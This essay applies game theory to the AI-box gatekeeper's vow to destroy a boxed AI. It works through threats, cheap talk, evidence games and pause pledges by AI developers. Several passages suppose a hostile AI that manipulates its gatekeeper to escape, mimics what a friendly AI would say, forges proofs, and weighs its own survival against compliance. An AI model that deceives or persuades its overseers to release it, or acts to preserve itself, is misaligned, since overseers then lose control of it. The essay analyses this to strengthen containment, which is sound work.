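The LessWrong gatekeeper is in much the same position as a leader who can still switch off the retaliation machine, because nothing holds the gatekeeper to the vow once the game begins. If the vow is meant to change the AI's behaviour, it is a threat that works only if the AI knows about it and believes it. The AI needn't know about the vow if the gatekeeper only wants to change their own behaviour.

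### A threat the AI can't avoid

A threat changes what people do only if they can avoid the punishment by complying. A parent who vows to drive home however the children behave gives them no reason to stop quarrelling. Similarly, the gatekeeper vows to destroy the AI after one sentence, whatever the AI says. An AI that believes this and cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer an honest sentence to a dishonest one.

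The AI may care about things other than survival. A participant in *AI box* suggested that a friendly AI with almost no chance of survival would do best to offer what advice it could in the time it had. But that AI would be helping because of its own aims, and would have done so without the vow. A hostile AI that expects to be destroyed whatever it writes has nothing to lose by behaving badly.

If the AI doubts a flat vow, it does have a reason to choose its words carefully. This doesn't help the gatekeeper, because the AI gains by saying whatever is most likely to make the gatekeeper break the vow, which may have little to do with being friendly. If it thinks a plain, useful answer would give it a 1% chance of survival and a manipulative one a 3% chance, it will manipulate.

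### What a conditional vow requires

The gatekeeper could instead vow to destroy the AI unless it does something specific, such as answering one question and then stopping. This combines a threat with a promise, and the AI has to believe both.

Say that destruction is worth 0 to the AI, staying in the box 10 and getting out 100. Let *a* be the chance that the gatekeeper destroys it even if it complies, and *b* the chance that the gatekeeper destroys it if it tries to get out, with success the only other outcome. The AI does better to comply if

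10(1 − *a*) > 100(1 − *b*).

The threat is weaker if the AI doubts that the gatekeeper will spare it for complying. If the AI is sure of this, *a* is 0 and the threat works when *b* is above 90%. If it thinks there is an even chance that the gatekeeper will destroy it anyway, *b* has to be above 95%. Under the flat vow, *a* is 1, so the left side is 0 and no threat can make compliance the better choice.

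The formula also depends on what the AI values. If life in the box is worth only 0.1 to it, *b* has to be above 99.9% even when the promise is fully reliable. Participants in the thread disagreed about how much an AI would mind being destroyed. One argued that a friendly AI shouldn't value its own existence for its own sake, and might accept destruction if people could build another friendly AI to do the same good. A hostile AI would be less likely to have a successor with the same aims, so on this view the threat would matter more to hostile AIs, which is what the gatekeeper wants. Another participant answered that most hostile AIs wouldn't value their own existence for its own sake either. A third assumed that the researchers would test copies of the AI, and an AI that expected another copy to survive would have less to fear.

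The promise is hard to believe because the gatekeeper will be tempted to break it. Once the AI has answered the question, the gatekeeper has what they wanted, and destroying the AI removes any remaining danger. One participant proposed promising AIs their freedom in return for solving a mathematical problem, then killing them and building new ones whenever another problem came up. An AI that foresaw this would have no reason to supply the solution. The gatekeeper is like Parfit's hitchhiker, who has to convince the driver that he will pay her after she has rescued him.

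The gatekeeper must also be able to tell whether the AI has complied. They can easily see whether it stopped after one answer, but they may not be able to tell whether that answer was honest. An AI that knows this can ignore a requirement to be honest.

### Protection from one's own later judgement

A flat vow to destroy the AI could help the gatekeeper even if the AI doesn't know about it, just as the ropes held Ulysses whether or not the Sirens knew about them. The vow could make the gatekeeper more likely to do tomorrow what they think best today. One gatekeeper player in the thread described this benefit when faced with a message they found disturbing. They said they valued their commitment to destroying AIs because it meant they wouldn't hesitate, so the vow was useful to them because they were going to keep it.

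A gatekeeper may reasonably trust the decision they made before reading anything from the AI over the one they would make afterwards. People don't usually have a good reason to distrust their later judgement for being better informed, and the guard at the door could do better by listening. But the gatekeeper's new information will come from the AI, which has an interest in the decision and may be very good at influencing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive in text conversations than elite debaters and professional canvassers.

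A vow may not provide much protection. The player who made the "if and only if" claim expected their precommitment to their friends to be weak. Someone who comes to believe that this AI should live can probably also come to believe that the vow was never meant for such a case. Ropes and automatic switches don't have this weakness.

### How much evidence would justify an exception?

A gatekeeper who makes an exception has to weigh the chance of sparing a friendly AI against the chance of sparing a hostile one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is friendly. Sparing a friendly AI is worth 1, sparing a hostile one does 100 times as much harm, and destroying either is worth 0. Without any evidence, sparing the AI is worth

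0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 100 = −79.8

on average, so the gatekeeper should destroy it.

Suppose the message contains evidence that a friendly AI would produce with probability *g* and a hostile one with probability *h*. For a gatekeeper who has seen it, the odds that the AI is friendly are 0.2*g* to 0.8*h*. Sparing the AI is worthwhile only if those odds are better than 100 to 1, which means being more than 99% sure that it is friendly. A friendly AI must therefore be more than 400 times as likely as a hostile one to produce the evidence (*g*/*h* > 400).

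If a friendly AI always produces the evidence, a hostile one must produce it less than 0.25% of the time. If a friendly AI produces it only half the time, the limit falls to 0.125%. Anything that leads the gatekeeper to spare a hostile AI adds to *h*, whether it is a forged proof, a misunderstanding or a moment of sympathy.

The threshold depends heavily on how likely the gatekeeper initially thinks it is that the AI is friendly. One gatekeeper player started from 1%, but another participant said that even a 20% chance of hostility would be high, which leaves an 80% chance that the AI is friendly.

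| Chance that the AI is friendly before it writes | How many times likelier the evidence must be from a friendly AI | Highest pass rate for hostile AIs if friendly ones always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 0.01% |
| 20% | 400 | 0.25% |
| 80% | 25 | 4% |

The harm matters just as much. One participant gave human extinction an effectively infinite weight. With that weight, if sparing the AI could lead to extinction and destroying it could not, no finite amount of evidence would justify an exception to the vow.

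A smaller exception, such as reading a second sentence while the AI stays in its box, needs less evidence. One participant said that being able to leave the AI in the box changed their values a lot. If hearing more from a hostile AI does only as much harm as hearing more from a friendly one does good, it is enough for the evidence to be more than four times as likely to come from a friendly AI as from a hostile one. But a conversation can lead to a release. If a second sentence gives a hostile AI a 1% chance of getting out, that risk alone does as much expected harm as sparing a friendly AI does good. Another participant objected that leaving the AI in the box only passes the decision to the next gatekeeper.

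If a hostile AI is just as likely as a friendly one to send any given message, the ratio is 1 and the gatekeeper learns nothing from the message. In a similar example from a participant in the thread, both kinds of AI have a 70% chance of making a certain move, so someone who thought there was a 1% chance of one kind should still think so after seeing the move. A gatekeeper who can learn nothing from the AI's messages should always keep the vow. An automatic switch would serve just as well, and nobody could talk it out of destroying the AI.

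A gatekeeper player replied that receiving no evidence of friendliness was itself evidence. This is true if friendly AIs can usually provide something that hostile ones can't. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of being friendly, and 90% of friendly AIs but only 0.1% of hostile ones would produce some proof. If the AI fails to produce it, the chance that it is friendly falls to about 2.4%. But if no proof can distinguish the two kinds, the lack of one leaves the chance at 20%.

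### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. Cheap talk can still be useful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something a receiver needs to know but who may have different interests. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth is in.

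For example, an employee knows how long a job will take, and her manager knows only that it could take anything from 0 to 10 days, with every length equally likely. He wants to allow exactly the right time, while she wants one day more. If he believed whatever number she gave, she would always add a day. But he can believe her if she says only whether the job is "short", meaning under three days, or "long". He then allows 1.5 days for a short job and 6.5 for a long one. If a job needs exactly three days, she wants four, which is 2.5 days away from either allowance, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. If it needs less, she prefers to say "short", because 1.5 days is closer than 6.5 to what she wants.

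If she wanted three extra days instead of one, no such division would work. He would ignore her and allow five days for every job. More generally, in Crawford and Sobel's model, messages can convey more when the two sides want more similar things.

The employee can be believed because someone with a short job doesn't want the longest possible allowance. This reasoning doesn't apply to the boxed AI if friendly and hostile AIs both want to survive. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) note in *Evidence Games* that when every type of speaker wants the same thing, adding messages that anyone can send doesn't help, since all of them will send whichever messages bring the highest reward. Participants in the thread reached the same conclusion about AIs, and one pointed out that a hostile AI would say whatever it thought people expected a friendly one to say.

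### When the listener can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. A job applicant can leave out a bad reference, for example, but she can't produce a good one that nobody wrote. Such evidence can distinguish between people who all want the same thing.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, asked how a listener should respond to such evidence, and whether the listener would need to commit to that response. In one of their examples, a television producer wants a guest with strong political views. Of every 100 candidates, 20 are hawks, 20 are doves, and 30 have no views and can only stay silent. The other 30 are pretenders, who also have no views but can talk like a hawk or a dove. Real hawks and doves can't imitate each other.

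The best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a clear view. The producer will then be wrong only about the pretenders, or 30% of the time. If he invited nobody, he would be wrong about all the hawks and doves, or 40% of the time.

The producer still wants to follow this rule after an interview if half the pretenders talk like hawks and half like doves. There are then 15 pretenders for every 20 real hawks, and the same for doves, so a candidate who sounds like either has a 57% chance of being one, and the producer wants to invite them. If every pretender talked like a dove, there would be 30 pretenders for every 20 real doves, and he would want to reject anyone who sounded like one. But the pretenders would then do better to talk like hawks.

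Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this holds more generally. Their proof applies when there are finitely many possible situations, the listener can only accept or reject, and the speaker always wants acceptance. Any rule that is best for the listener is then also credible, meaning that in some equilibrium the listener follows it without having committed to anything. The listener also gains nothing by making acceptance partly random. Both results hold even if some mistakes are much worse than others, so they cover a gatekeeper for whom sparing a hostile AI is 100 times as bad as destroying a friendly one.

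Hart and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2017) extended this kind of result to rewards that vary in size. In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The rest have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean pays 50, the group's average value, to everyone who shows nothing.

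The dean can't do better by announcing a salary policy in advance. To get professors to reveal bad news, he would have to pay them at least as much for revealing it as for staying silent, even though they are worth less than the others who stay silent. Hart and colleagues prove that commitment makes no difference in a large class of such cases. They assume that speakers can show all or part of their evidence but can't forge any, that every speaker wants the highest possible reward, that telling the whole truth has at least a slight advantage, and that the listener does worse the further the reward is from the right one.

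A vow therefore adds nothing to a gatekeeper's sound judgement if the evidence is good enough. Suppose a friendly AI always produces the evidence and a hostile one does so one time in 1,000. A gatekeeper who sees the evidence can be 99.6% sure that the AI is friendly, which is enough to spare it. If they don't see it, they know that the AI is hostile and want to destroy it. Either way, they already want to do what the best rule requires. A vow can still help someone whose judgement may fail, by keeping them to the rule.

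Glazer and Rubinstein also show that their result can fail when there are three actions. A doctor can illustrate their counterexample. Of every ten patients, four have illness A and six have illness B, and each illness has its own drug. The right drug is worth 1 to the doctor, the wrong one −1 and no drug 0. All the patients want drug A most, then drug B, then no drug. Patients with illness B can show or hide a test result that proves they have it, while those with illness A have nothing to show.

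The doctor does best to give drug B to anyone who shows the test result and nothing to anyone else. Every patient with illness B then shows it, and her payoff is 0.6 per patient. But she then knows that a patient who shows nothing has illness A, and she will want to give them drug A. If the patients expect her to do that, those with illness B have a reason to hide their results, and her equilibrium payoff is only 0.2. Her rule therefore raises her payoff by 0.4 per patient, as long as she never makes an exception, even though each exception would look sensible.

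A gatekeeper who can destroy, keep or release the AI also has three actions, but is probably more like the dean than the doctor. For a patient with illness A, the middle option is the worst. But keeping a friendly AI in its box is presumably worse than releasing it and better than destroying it, which fits Hart and colleagues' assumptions.

All of this requires evidence that a hostile AI can't easily forge, and it isn't obvious that a boxed AI could supply any. One participant in the thread thought the rules prevented the gatekeeper from inspecting the AI's code, so the gatekeeper couldn't check a proof of friendliness. Another thought that such a proof might be too difficult for the whole organisation to verify. A third suggested asking only for formal proofs and checking them with a simple program, without letting any human read them. That might work for a mathematical theorem, but proving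 a theorem shows only that the AI is good at mathematics, and a hostile AI could be just as good.

### The argument of 2013, premise by premise

The player's first premise, that the organisers chose a human over an automatic switch, fairly describes the imaginary laboratory. Another participant also wondered why anyone had given the gatekeeper the power to release the AI, when a text conversation didn't require it. Yudkowsky actually used a human because he wanted to show that a person could be persuaded, which he couldn't have done with a switch.

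The next premise, that choosing a human makes sense only if the organisers wanted the AI to have a chance of surviving, is too strong. Besides needing someone to ask questions, the organisers might have wanted to learn from the AI's first message how it would behave. One participant suggested that if people could restore a destroyed AI later, the laboratory should automate the destruction and have a human read the messages afterwards to decide which AIs to revive. The human would then have an important job even though every AI would be destroyed on schedule.

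Even if the organisers wanted some AIs to survive, they wouldn't need the gatekeeper to break a vow. They could tell the gatekeeper which evidence would justify an exception. If a program could recognise that evidence, they could build the exception into the switch and do without the gatekeeper. They would need a human only if a person could judge the evidence and a program couldn't, and that kind of judgement may be the easiest for a persuasive AI to mislead.

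The unstated assumption was that a gatekeeper who is certain to destroy every AI does the same thing as an automatic switch. This is true of the AI's survival, but the gatekeeper may still read something worth knowing from the AI before destroying it.

The player then concluded that the vow could be valuable only as a sieve. This is wrong because a vow might also protect the gatekeeper against their own later judgement. A perfect sieve, which would spare every friendly AI and no hostile one, would be worth 0.2 on the figures used earlier. Suppose instead that a gatekeeper has no sieve and a 5% chance of sparing the AI, whether it is friendly or hostile. A vow that reduces that chance to 1% is worth 0.04 × 79.8, or about 3.2, so even a moderately effective vow can be worth about 16 times as much as a perfect sieve. A vow that reduced the chance to zero would be worth still more.

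One gatekeeper player's sieve let through AIs that sent an enticing first message. The player admitted that useful information wasn't evidence of friendliness, but thought it was a good reason to keep listening. If a hostile AI can be as useful as a friendly one, it is about as likely to pass this sieve, so the sieve's ratio is close to 1. The ratio would have to be above 400 to justify sparing the AI.

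The final step, from having a sieve to breaking the vow, holds only if the vow made no allowance for the sieve. If it did, and the AI has a 20% chance of being friendly, a gatekeeper with a good sieve might spare it about 20% of the time without ever breaking the vow.

One could reply in the player's favour that people have little reason to build an AI if they are going to destroy every one. One participant made a similar point about complete isolation, asking why anyone would spend time building an AI that nobody could ever learn from or release. This shows that an AI has to be useful to someone to be worth building, but not that it has to survive. People could ask it to solve a hard problem, check the answer and then destroy it. But a vow to destroy the AI whatever it does makes this less promising, because it gives a hostile AI no reason to answer well. The laboratory would have to rely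 on AIs that were friendly anyway, or on answers that it could check whatever the AI's motives were.

The reply also concerns the decision to build the AI, which the gatekeeper doesn't make. If the organisers expect to destroy every AI and learn nothing, they were probably wrong to build one. But the AI already exists when the gatekeeper decides, and sparing it without good evidence is still worth −79.8, regardless of the money spent building it.

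### Developers' pledges to pause

Real AI developers have also made conditional vows, though about their own work rather than as threats to an AI. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described "if-then commitments", under which a developer would need certain safeguards if a model had a certain dangerous capability, and would delay its development or release until they were ready. Anthropic's policy at the time committed it to pause as needed, and OpenAI's ruled out further development of models above a certain level of risk. Google DeepMind said it would pause work or add other protections. A developer that carried on with a less capable model would be keeping such a pledge, because the condition for pausing wouldn't have been met. But the pledges were voluntary, so a company could also release itself by rewriting its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new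 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.
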